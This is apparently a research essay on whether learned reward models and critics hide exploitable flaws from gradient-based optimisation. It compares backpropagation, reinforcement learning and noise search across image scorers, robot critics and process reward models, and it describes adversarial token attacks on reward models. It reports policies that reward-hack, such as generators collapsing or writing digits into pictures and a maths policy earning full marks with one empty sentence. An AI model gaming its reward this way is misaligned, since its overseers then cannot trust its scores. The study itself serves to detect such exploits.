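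Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, controls the size of gradients but does not correct this imbalance. When Clark and colleagues backpropagated through all 50 steps against PickScore, a scorer trained on human choices between images, a very tight limit of 0.001 improved training substantially and a limit of 1,000 impeded it. With K = 1, the limit made almost no difference. Adam's running averages of past gradients may explain part of this. After one gradient a thousand times the usual size, Adam at their settings takes steps only about 3% of the normal size, even a hundred updates later. A developer could mistake this slow progress for a sign that the reward has no exploits left.

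Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates against HPSv2 and got the following average scores on its benchmark.

| Steps that received a gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| all 50 | 0.3033 |
| last 30 | 0.3116 |
| last 10 | 0.3431 |
| last 5 | 0.3500 |
| last 1 | 0.3467 |

Backpropagating through the full chain raised the score less than half as much as backpropagating through only the last five steps, although every fine-tuning run used the same scorer, generator and number of updates. A developer who had tried only the full chain would have badly underestimated how far the score could rise.

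Other researchers got different results from similar cuts. Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, which is why ReFL picks its late step at random. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who report HPSv2 on a different scale, raised it from 2.74 to 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. They used a different version of Stable Diffusion and different training settings, so the disagreement can't be traced to one cause, but it shows that a stalled score may reflect the training recipe more than the scorer.

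Truncation can also keep training from finding an exploit, and better tuning can't fix this. Suppose a two-step sampler sets a layout a in the early step and a colour balance b in the late step, the reward is 3a − (b − 1)², and large values of a are exploits. With K = 1, the gradient with respect to a is zero by construction, although the scorer's slope towards the exploit is steep and smooth. Training moves b to 1 and stops. It misses the exploit because the training method discards the gradient with respect to a, not because the scorer's gradients are masked.

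It is less clear whether real exploits depend on the early steps, but layout does. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time and found that early steps mostly determine what a picture contains, while late steps determine fine detail. ReFL leaves out the early steps because Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to the guesses x̂_0 during the first 15 of 40 steps and could generally tell good pictures from bad ones only after step 30. AlignProp's random K does reach the beginning of the chain, but the first step gets a gradient in only about one update in fifty, and the formula doesn't scale up that rare term. An exploit that requires a different composition could therefore get little or no gradient under any of these methods, so a training run in which no exploit appears would be weak evidence that the scorer resists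 exploitation.

### What backpropagation found anyway

These runs usually showed signs of exploitation. With backpropagation through the full denoising chain, AlignProp's generator collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and produced the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues saw collapse after training on 45 animal names against the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. They consider this collapse useful because finding the gap between a reward and the intended behaviour is a step towards fixing the reward.

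Clark and colleagues added dropout to the aesthetic predictor, which switches off random parts of the network at each evaluation, but the generator still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%. Random scorers can produce misleading gradients, as an ensemble with conflicting slopes does, but here even heavy randomness did not stop the gradient from driving the generator to collapse.

Learned scorers built for different purposes failed too. Training against HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic, and the longer-trained model sometimes produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the generator was trained against a scorer that measures how well an image matches its prompt, the match kept improving while the pictures got worse. Clark and colleagues also rewarded the generator for fooling an image classifier. When asked for a mouse, it drew a mouse-shaped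 animal with cat-like textures. The classifier's gradient was informative enough for training to find this weakness.

The results also weaken the worry about early steps. Training a generator only through its last step changes its earlier steps too, because all the steps share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights only at the end of the chain, they needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially. One model trained through the last step almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when asked to, while the original did so less than half the time. Content can therefore change without any gradient through the early steps, but it does so as a side effect, because the update doesn't measure whether a different early step would have raised the score.

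A high score didn't always mean that the generator had exploited the reward model. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked online workers to compare pictures from generators trained on HPSv2, and collected 500 responses for each task. The workers preferred the image quality of AlignProp's pictures over the untrained generator's in 79.2% of comparisons, so much of the increase in score at that stage of training probably reflected better pictures. Prabhudesai and colleagues still list over-optimisation of imperfect rewards as a limitation of their method.

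These results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are old by the field's standards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier suggestion, contrary to the masking hypothesis, that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. If generally true, this would make a scorer that survived backpropagation fairly safe, but the record of reinforcement learning on image scorers does not support that confidence.

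### Reinforcement learning against image scorers

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They used a sampler that adds a little Gaussian noise at every step, so the probability of each step given the previous picture is known exactly. The gradient is

E[ r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ].

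The final score multiplies the log-probability term of every step, including the first. The signal for an early step therefore doesn't have to pass back through the later steps, where it could explode or vanish. The signal is noisy, though, because the method gives all 50 steps the same score whether or not they affected it.

DDPO turned a generator of naturalistic pictures into one that made artistic drawings when it optimized for the LAION aesthetic predictor's score. Black and colleagues also used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to describe each picture, and rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. When the prompt asked for a given number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, as in one example with "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA's description is discrete text, so this reward can't be backpropagated through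 directly, and the case can't show whether a gradient method would have missed the exploit.

Black and colleagues also tested ImageReward, training a single model on four prompts with no penalty for drifting from the original generator. They tracked the LAION aesthetic score as an independent measure, and it fell for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", within 25,000 reward queries. They call this over-optimisation but add that it was neither severe nor unreasonably fast. A lower aesthetic score is also weaker evidence of an exploit than a human judgement would be.

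DDPO can also miss high-scoring outputs. The original generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed. The model learned it only by transfer from easier prompts. DDPO likewise misses any exploit that the generator never samples.

Most image generators from 2025 and 2026 are flow models, which turn noise into a picture by following a learned direction of movement. Their sampler is deterministic, so there is no probability to differentiate. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding Gaussian noise to each step and correcting the direction of movement to match. DanceGRPO uses the same idea for diffusion and flow models, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026). Both then apply GRPO.

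These methods exploited their rewards readily. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) ran both on two flow models, Flux and SD3.5-M, with rewards for following instructions, for PickScore and for rendering text. The training scores rose quickly while the independent scores fell sharply. DanceGRPO's pictures developed horizontal and vertical stripes. In another failure, text filled more and more of the picture until the policy had completely hacked the reward. *GRPO-Guard* attributes these failures to the algorithm's clipping rule and corrects the rule. But the reward still gave high scores to damaged pictures, so the exploits were in the reward, regardless of what led the policy to them.

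When Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train against HPSv2, picture quality collapsed at around step 160, but it lasted longer with UnifiedReward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found unrealistic pictures full of artefacts across a wide range of rewards. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method based on the observation that hacking often happens where the scorer is most uncertain. It also reports a classification that divides the damage into excessive stylisation and deformed content. A deformed body or a changed layout probably depends more on early denoising steps than a change of colour does, but none of these studies compared how reinforcement learning and backpropagation differ in the two kinds of damage.

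### Searching over the starting noise

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and search over the noise it starts from. The simplest version is best-of-n selection. Xu and colleagues picked the best of 64 pictures with each of several scorers and found that selection by ImageReward improved the pictures' match to the prompt and their appeal to people. Clark and colleagues used the best of 16 as a baseline for HPSv2. Neither group reports exploits among the selected pictures, but best-of-n is a weak search. If 1% of a generator's pictures are exploits, a set of 16 has only a 15% chance of including one, and a set of 64 has a 47% chance.

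DOODL, another baseline in Clark and colleagues' comparison, backpropagates the reward through the sampler to update the starting noise instead of the weights. They ran 20 Adam updates per image and rescaled the noise after each one, which made generation about 60 times slower. DOODL can find starting points that random draws would never reach, but its gradient passes through the same long chain of sampling steps that caused trouble for full backpropagation. Hwang and Sung's one-step generator has no such chain. In all these cases, the search is limited to images the frozen generator can produce, while a trained policy can produce others.

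### The missing comparison

No scorer in this literature clearly looked safe under backpropagation but failed under reinforcement learning or noise search, and none clearly showed the reverse. The table lists the reported results for each scorer.

| Scorer | Backpropagation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | collapse to similar high-scoring pictures (Clark and colleagues) | drift towards artistic drawings (Black and colleagues) |
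| HPSv2 | less diversity and realism (Clark and colleagues) | oversaturation and collapse (Wang and colleagues) |
| PickScore | less diversity and realism (Clark and colleagues) | independent scores fell sharply (*GRPO-Guard*) |
| ImageReward | better pictures, with safeguards against overfitting (Xu and colleagues) | aesthetic score fell on one prompt of four (Black and colleagues) |
| LLaVA's descriptions | not tried | numbers written into the picture (Black and colleagues) |

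ImageReward comes closest to the pattern that masking would produce, but the ReFL and DDPO runs differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. ReFL mixed in the generator's ordinary training loss to avoid what Xu and colleagues call "rapid overfitting", and it sent gradients only through late denoising steps. DDPO ran without a penalty. ReFL's clean result could come from the added loss, the restriction to late steps or the scorer.

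The aesthetic predictor's gradient was informative, but an early comparison made it look masked because the gradient-based method used it poorly. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which uses the scorer's gradient to adjust each picture during sampling without changing the weights. On 50 pictures of a wolf, the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.14 with guidance and to 6.63 with DDPO. DDPO does not use the scorer's gradient, and Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free method beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign of masking. Clark and colleagues later reported a bug in Black and colleagues' original version of this reward, so the exact figures are uncertain. Prabhudesai and colleagues then trained on the same kind of predictor by backpropagating through the sampler and reached 8.94, against 7.18 for DDPO.

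Some evidence suggests that image scorers' gradients change quickly from one picture to the next. Clark and colleagues improved their last-step method by repeatedly adding fresh noise to a finished picture, denoising it, and summing the scorer's gradients at the resulting versions. To save computation, they also tried reusing the original picture's gradient for every version, but training became unstable and failed, possibly because a gradient computed at one version was not valid at another. This failure is closer to what masking would require than anything in the table, but averaging over versions was enough to restore learning.

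Selective reporting limits what the published runs can show. For their picture comparisons, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last saved model before each run began to deteriorate. This is reasonable for presenting a method, but it hides how each scorer eventually fails. The studies also used different independent measures of quality, and some relied on looking at pictures.

A matched experiment would fix one scorer, one generator, one set of prompts and one penalty for drift. Some runs would backpropagate through only the last step, and others through the last five steps, a random number of steps or the whole chain. The remaining runs would use DDPO or Flow-GRPO, and search over the starting noise. Each run would continue until its score stopped rising. Human raters who didn't know which method made each picture would then judge the highest-scoring pictures from each run.

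If reinforcement learning found a kind of exploit that every backpropagation run missed, the cause could be either the scorer or the chain of denoising steps. To tell which, the experimenters could start from ordinary pictures of the same prompts and follow the scorer's gradient with respect to the pixels, leaving out the sampler. If this search reached exploits similar to those reinforcement learning found, the scorer's gradient was sound and the denoising chain had lost the signal. If it failed even when started close to an exploit, the problem would more likely be in the scorer.

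## Control policies trained through a critic

Robotics researchers have carried out part of that matched experiment by maximising one kind of learned scorer with both gradients and sampling. The scorer is a critic, a network that predicts how much future reward a robot will collect if it takes a given action in a given state. The policy, which these papers call the actor, outputs actions such as joint torques or gripper movements. An exploit of a critic is an action with a high predicted value but a low actual return.

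### The deterministic policy gradient

Write Q(s, a) for the critic's prediction for action a in state s. If the robot had only a few possible actions, it could score each one and take the best. Torques and positions vary continuously, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that finding the best action would then take a global maximisation at every step. The deterministic policy gradient replaces that search with a small step uphill:

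∇_φ J = E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_φ π_φ(s) ], with the first factor taken at a = π_φ(s).

Here π_φ(s) is the actor's output and φ its parameters, so this is a pathwise gradient through the critic. The critic learns at the same time from recorded experience. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · Q(s′, π_φ(s′)),

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards.

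In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues built the DDPG algorithm on this update. DDPG solved more than 20 simulated tasks, including walking and driving a car, with the same settings for every task. *ACE* (2018) points out that no theorem guarantees that DDPG improves the policy when it learns from experience collected by a different policy.

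### A value curve with two peaks

Suppose that in one state the action is a single number between −3 and 3, and the critic's curve is

Q(a) = 0.6 · e^(−(a+1)²/2) + e^(−50(a−2)²).

This curve has a broad peak of height 0.6 at a = −1 and a narrow peak of height 1 at a = 2. At a = 0 the slope is −0.36, so the actor moves left and settles at −1. It settles there from any starting point below about 1.64, which is 77% of the range. A sampler that scores 64 random actions has an 89% chance of finding one that scores above 0.6, because the narrow peak exceeds 0.6 over 3.4% of the range.

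If action 2 really returns 1, the actor has missed a better action. If it really returns 0.2, the narrow peak is an error of the critic, and the sampler has found an exploit that the actor avoided. The critic's curve is the same in both cases, so only trying the action can distinguish them. Unlike the zero slope in the threshold example, the gradient here is accurate everywhere, but from most starting points it leads to the other peak. A real actor uses one network for all states, so updates for other states can sometimes move its action across the valley.

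### Gradient ascent also finds the critic's errors

The valley protects the actor only from errors that lie beyond it. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, the deterministic policy gradient makes the critic overestimate. The proof compares a small step along the critic's gradient with one of equal size along the gradient of the true value. The first step raises the critic's prediction at least as much as the second does, and raises the true value no more. If the critic does not underestimate the value after the second step by too much on average, it overestimates the value after the first.

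They then measured the effect in two simulated walking tasks. Over a million training steps, they compared DDPG's average prediction for 10,000 states with the return the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high.

Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the target. This can make the predictions too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider that much less harmful than making them too high, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. TD3 also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow peak is averaged with the lower values around it. They introduced this technique, called target policy smoothing, because a deterministic policy can "overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate". In the two-peak example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation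 of 0.2 lowers the narrow peak to about 0.45 and leaves the broad one at 0.59, so the broad peak is now higher.

The table gives the average return at the end of training, over ten runs, for TD3 and for versions without one of these parts.

| Task | TD3 | Without the lower of two critics | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,393 |
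| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,034 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 4,155 |

Taking the lower prediction mattered a great deal in three of the four tasks. This suggests that gradient ascent was finding the critic's errors and that these errors harmed performance, so gradient masking did not hide all of the critics' flaws. Removing smoothing lowered the return in all four tasks, but by less than 1,000 points in each.

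### Different optimisers on one critic

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a critic without an actor, using 580,000 grasps by seven real robot arms. They chose each action with the cross-entropy method, which uses only the critic's scores. It scores 64 random actions, fits a Gaussian to the best 6, draws 64 more from it and repeats the selection. They used this method partly because actors are unstable to train and partly because the critic's surface has many peaks, with high values for reaching towards objects and low values for reaching into the gaps between them.

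Sampling can miss a peak too. If two of the best six actions in the example lie on the narrow peak and four on the broad one, the fitted Gaussian centres on 0, which is on neither peak. Each draw from it has about a 2.1% chance of scoring above 0.6 on the narrow peak, compared with 3.4% for a uniform draw. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the method as only moderately robust to local optima, and only when actions have few dimensions. They reached 96% grasp success on unseen objects but did not train an actor on the same critic, so the result does not show how much the sampler contributed.

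Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, came closer to isolating the optimiser. They define an actor's suboptimality in a state as

Δ = max_a Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)),

the gap between the best value on the critic's surface and the value of the action the actor chose. This is the counterpart of the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues defined for classifiers. To make the gap large, they altered standard walking tasks so that only actions inside certain spheres had any effect, which gave the critic several separate peaks. In a restricted pendulum task, a TD3 actor ended at a low peak of its own final critic.

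Their method, SAVO, adds further actors, each trained on a modified critic that raises every value below the best action found so far to that action's value:

Ψ(s, a) = max(Q(s, a), Q(s, a†)),

where a† is that action. In the two-peak example with a† = −1, this removes the broad peak but leaves a flat surface with zero slope over about 97% of the range. Jain and colleagues therefore train a smooth network to imitate Ψ and follow its gradient instead. Attackers of image classifiers used the same device when they replaced a flat component with a differentiable stand-in. The robot finally takes whichever actor's action the original critic rates highest.

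SAVO outperformed both a single TD3 actor and an actor that also scored random nearby actions, in tests on seven tasks with ten runs each. On the unrestricted walking tasks, SAVO and the simpler methods all reached optimal performance, so SAVO's advantage depended on the shape of the critic's surface.

In the test most relevant here, Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed all but one actor and kept the critic. Performance dropped considerably although the critic had not changed, so a single actor trained by gradient ascent had failed to find high-value actions on a good critic. Periodically resetting and retraining parts of a TD3 agent's networks did not help in a grid-world task.

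This is strong evidence that an actor can miss the actions a learned scorer rates highest, but those actions were good ones that earned the robot more reward. The experiment doesn't show that actors miss exploits equally often. It also conflicts with Fujimoto and colleagues on smoothing. Jain and colleagues left smoothing out of SAVO and found this to be one of the method's most important features, because neighbouring actions can have very different real values. Inserting a peg, for example, succeeds only within a small range of actions. A narrow peak in the scorer's ratings may therefore reflect a precise skill or an error, and smoothing suppresses both.

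### Diffusion policies

Some recent policies generate actions by removing noise step by step, as image generators do. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that backpropagating a critic's value through these steps takes a lot of computation and often makes training noisy and unstable, as Clark and colleagues found for images.

One way to avoid this is to retrain the policy on recorded actions, weighting each by e^(βQ), where Q is the critic's value for the action and β sets how strongly the policy favours high values. This uses the critic's values without its gradient. With β = 10, the action on the narrow peak gets nearly 60 times the weight of the action on the broad one, whether the narrow peak is real or an error. Liang and colleagues object that such weights make training unstable and let a few samples dominate it.

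Their method trains one policy with weights σ(βQ) and another with weights 1 − σ(βQ), all between 0 and 1, where σ is the logistic function. It combines the two when it generates an action:

π ∝ π₊^(1+ω) / π₋^ω,

where ω sets the greediness. In the example, the weights for π₊ are nearly equal on the two peaks, but with ω = 1 the combined policy again favours the narrow peak by a factor of nearly 60. The bounded weights stabilise training, but an error in the critic keeps its influence on the final action. The method is limited instead by the recorded data, since an overrated action that the data and the reference policy don't cover gets no weight at all.

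### Exact and sampled gradients in simulators

If a simulator is differentiable, a trainer can backpropagate through the physics instead of using a critic. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) list uses for such simulators, including recovering a material's properties from video and designing a robot's body together with its controller. Because a simulator's formulas are known, researchers can study when an exact gradient helps without a learned scorer's errors affecting the results.

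*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) examines chaotic systems, in which small initial changes grow into large ones. The gradient through many simulated steps can grow exponentially, as it can through a long chain of denoising steps. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the loss along one direction in parameter space was smooth for short runs and jagged for long ones. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the long-run loss, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the run.

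Their simplest illustration is a bowl with ripples,

l(x) = 0.1 · sin(kx) + (x/10)² + 0.1,

which they smooth with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3. Take x = 5. With fast ripples, k = 20, the noise averages them out and leaves only the bowl's slope of 0.1. A pathwise sample has a variance of 2, because the local slope swings between about −1.9 and 2.1. A score-function sample with a good baseline has a variance of about 0.08, so it needs roughly 26 times fewer samples for the same precision. With slow ripples, k = 1, the order reverses, and the pathwise estimate needs nearly 30 times fewer. A reward model with fine ripples would put a developer in the first situation. The image scorers whose gradients seemed to change quickly from one picture to the next may be examples.

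Suh and colleagues give a bound on the variance of the sampled estimate that grows with the number of time steps and action dimensions but does not depend on how steep the simulator is. The exact gradient therefore has the advantage in smooth problems with many dimensions or long horizons, but can lose it when contacts are stiff or the motion is chaotic.

An exact gradient can also push a policy past a point where its reward drops suddenly. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, the goal is for a ball to transfer as much momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. Aiming further out increases the momentum until the ball misses the bar. The pathwise gradient pushed the aim past the edge, and the optimiser could not recover. With the sampled gradient, the optimiser settled at a safe distance from the edge because some of the samples had missed the bar. Backpropagation through a reward model can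 similarly miss an upward jump in reward that leads to an exploit, or a downward jump that marks a sudden loss of quality.

Suh and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving the pathwise one a weight α, and limit that weight by the condition

ε + α · B ≤ tolerated error,

where B is the distance between the two estimates and ε is the uncertainty of the sampled one. If the estimates disagree strongly, the method relies mostly on sampling. If there are too few samples to make ε small, it uses sampling alone.

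### A scorer that keeps learning

A developer usually keeps a reward model fixed while the policy trains, but keeps retraining a critic on what happens when the robot acts. If the actor moves to an overrated action, the robot tries it and gets little reward, and the next updates lower the critic's prediction. An error that the actor never approaches can go uncorrected. Fujimoto and colleagues explored with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In the two-peak example, noise that small would almost never take an actor at −1 to the narrow peak. Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots took a random action 20% of the time in the later stages of data collection. If those actions were uniform over the example's range, about one visit in 150 would test the upper part of the narrow peak, and training could remove an error there before any optimiser exploited it.

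An untested error in the critic can start to affect training when the developer changes the optimiser. The target y uses the value of the actor's next action, so an overrated action that the actor never takes doesn't affect the predictions for earlier states. If the developer switches to sampling, the target uses the best action the sampler finds. In the example, the sampler finds the overrated action, which raises the target for the preceding state by about 0.4, and further updates spread the error to earlier states.

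The results of *QT-Opt* fit this account. Robots trained only on the stored grasps succeeded on 87% of attempts with unseen objects, and this rose to 96% after 28,000 more grasps by the current policy. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new grasps let the policy "quickly correct erroneous and over-optimistic extrapolations", though the new data may have helped in other ways. Taking the lower of two predictions raised success from 63% to 81% when the robots learned only from stored grasps, but made little difference in simulation, where they kept collecting new ones.

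The variety of the stored data also mattered. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues collected one dataset with a scripted policy and another with a partly trained policy, each of which succeeded on about 30% of grasps. Training on 300,000 steps from the scripted policy gave 20% success, and training on the same number from the partly trained policy gave 37%. An even mixture of the same total size gave 86%. The scripted policy had tried only a narrow range of actions in each state, so the critic had little evidence about other actions.

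A fixed reward model resembles a critic trained only on stored data, because the policy's new outputs don't correct it unless people judge those outputs and the developer retrains the reward model.

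## A process reward model that withstood gradient search but not reinforcement learning

Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to attack three fixed process reward models, and trained policies against two of them with reinforcement learning. One of the two, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, seemed to resist the gradient attack, but the policy trained against it reached the maximum score with an answer that contained no mathematics. No other experiment published by October 2026 appears to come closer to the pattern gradient masking would produce. Tiwari and colleagues don't discuss masking, so applying the idea to their results is an inference.

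### The gradient attack

Two of the models belong to the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM family and have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each step, a Skywork model estimates the probability that the solution will succeed, and the last step's estimate is the total score. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and its total score is the lowest step score. A total of 0.6 from a Skywork model therefore doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from the Qwen model.

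Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They searched for a single sequence of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that, when added to each solution, would raise the average score. The flawed solutions themselves did not change, so a large increase in score would be an exploit. They searched using Gumbel-softmax with the growing entropy penalty and only one random seed. They then added the resulting tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

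For the Skywork models, the tokens went after the solution, where they directly affect the last step. For the Qwen model, they went between the question and the solution. Each step's score depends only on the question and the text up to that step, so text added after a wrong step can't raise that step's score.

| Reward model and problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
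| Skywork-1.5B, attacked problems | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B, new problems | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B, attacked problems | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B, new problems | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, attacked problems | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen, new problems | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The attack quadrupled Skywork-1.5B's score, and the same tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, worked almost as well on the new problems. Skywork-7B's score rose only slightly. Tiwari and colleagues call this partial robustness and attribute it to the model's size. The Qwen model's score fell at every length, and they conclude that the model "resists optimization entirely". They suggest that taking the minimum over steps protects it, because raising one step's score lowers others.

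### What reinforcement learning found

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the reward model's score. With the Qwen reward model, the average reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had converged on one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the small model could solve almost none of these problems before training. The sentence is stronger evidence. It is useless as an answer, but it contains no mistakes, so a reward model that looks for mistakes gives it full marks.

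The Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest step score, which makes this exploit easy to reach. If a solution's steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.40, its overall score is 0.20, but stopping after the first step raises it to 0.98. Deleting later steps doesn't change the scores of earlier ones, and removing numbers can't lower their minimum, so cutting a solution short never lowers its overall score. A policy that already tends to open with a harmless sentence only has to learn to stop there.

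Tiwari and colleagues had seen signs of this weakness in their first tests, which made fixed changes to the text. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average when they changed the numbers in a question but not in its solution, but by only 0.07 when they removed the question altogether. The model detected contradictions between question and solution, but its score hardly depended on whether there was a question for the solution to answer.

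When trained against Skywork-1.5B, the policy instead learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Skywork takes its total reward from the last step, so stopping early has no guaranteed benefit. This may be why the policy didn't learn to stop after an opening sentence.

To measure how much of the gain in Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, a share they attribute to stylistic shortcuts.

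Rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 is much larger than rewording normally causes, although the 0.02 figure comes from the larger model. The other 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because rewording preserves false steps and needless complexity, and accuracy during training stayed below 4%. Exploitation could therefore account for well over 43% of the gain.

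### Whether the Qwen model's gradients were masked

The gradient attack missed the empty opening sentence because that exploit lay outside its search set, like the logo in the contrast-dial example. It could only add tokens in front of a flawed solution, while GRPO could change the whole answer, including its length. Adding tokens cannot delete the flawed solution, so even a perfect search over added tokens would have missed this exploit.

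GRPO's success therefore doesn't show that the gradients were masked, but it does contradict Tiwari and colleagues' claim that the gradient attack establishes "worst-case bounds". For the Qwen model, the attack reached a score of 0.437, and ordinary training then reached 1.0. The attack can bound only the scores of flawed solutions with added text.

The attack may also have missed exploits inside its own search set. The main evidence is that the optimiser was meant to raise the score but ended far below the score of the unaltered solutions, so it apparently failed.

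This argument needs a correction because the search started from a random mixture of tokens, not from the unaltered solutions. That mixture can itself lower the score. In the 100-token run on Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from 0.11 at the start of the search to 0.95, while the unaltered solutions averaged 0.237. The Qwen search may also have started low and climbed. The attack couldn't return the original solution, because it had to insert exactly the set number of tokens.

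Some harmless insertion would probably have kept the score near 0.658, and if so, the optimiser still failed. Making solutions wordier lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.01 on average, and the empty opening sentence earned full marks as an answer. Neither test placed text in front of a flawed solution, but a bland introductory paragraph probably wouldn't lower the score by 0.22, as 100 optimised tokens did, and a single space or line break probably wouldn't lower it by 0.30, as one optimised token did.

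The results on new problems also suggest that the gradient search failed. An attack that overfits gains more on the problems it trained on than on new ones, but with 100 tokens, the Qwen attack lost 0.22 on its training problems and only 0.04 on the new ones.

If the optimiser failed, the cause could be masking or poor settings. Taking the minimum over step scores gives a reason to suspect masking, because only the lowest-scoring step of a solution passes back a gradient at a time. The added tokens also come before the solution, so they can raise that step's score only by changing the context in which the reward model reads it.

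However, the gradients were of some use. To see how much reward remained near each token sequence, Tiwari and colleagues varied the sequence slightly and measured the volume under the reward surface. For the Qwen model with 100 tokens, this volume was 1.570 around the optimised sequence and 0.421 around a random one. The optimiser had therefore found a much better region than a random choice would have, though its score was still below that of the unaltered solutions. With a single token, both volumes were 1.420, so the optimiser did no better than a random choice.

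The search settings are a plausible alternative cause. The entropy penalty adds up over all the inserted positions, and its weight rises to 0.1 by the end of the search. If each of 100 positions still splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens, the total entropy is about 32.5 and the penalty at the final weight is about 3.25, while the reward can't exceed 1. Late in the search, settling each position on one token would therefore lower the loss far more than raising the score would. The same settings worked on Skywork-1.5B, which makes a programming error unlikely, but that attack was easier because it changed the last step directly.

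Alternatively, the set may contain no strong exploit. The minimum may protect the Qwen model against added text, as Tiwari and colleagues suggest, because an insertion has to raise the score of every low-scoring step at once. If so, the attack failed to find even a harmless insertion, but a better attack would have found only harmless ones.

The samples are too small to settle this. Before any tokens were added, the Qwen model gave the eight flawed solutions from 2024 an average score of 0.658 and the eight from 2025 an average of 0.287. If most individual scores are near 0 or 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.17, so even this large gap could be due to chance. Since no score can exceed 1, at least three of the eight flawed solutions from 2024 must have scored above 0.5 without any attack, which makes the model a poor example of resistance to exploitation.

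In the Qwen case, the gradient attack clearly searched too narrow a set, and its optimiser probably also performed badly within that set. Masking might explain part of the poor performance, but its effect can't be separated from that of unsuitable settings using these data.

### Similar collapses with other process reward models

A search to October 2026 found no replication of the gradient attack on the Qwen model and no published reply to it. Tiwari and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, with a summary that repeats the accuracy figure of under 4% and adds no new measurements. An earlier paper of theirs covered only the fixed changes to text.

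Cheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse under reinforcement learning. They weighted the step rewards to approximate the minimum over steps, which delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it when the process reward model was the only source of reward. In one run, the policy's training scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the step-by-step scoring, because the reward model rates each step without knowing that no more text will follow.

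The same reward model had done well at selecting answers. When Cheng and colleagues used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for a majority vote. Selecting among that many answers still didn't expose the flaw, presumably because the fixed policy almost never wrote "Thank you."

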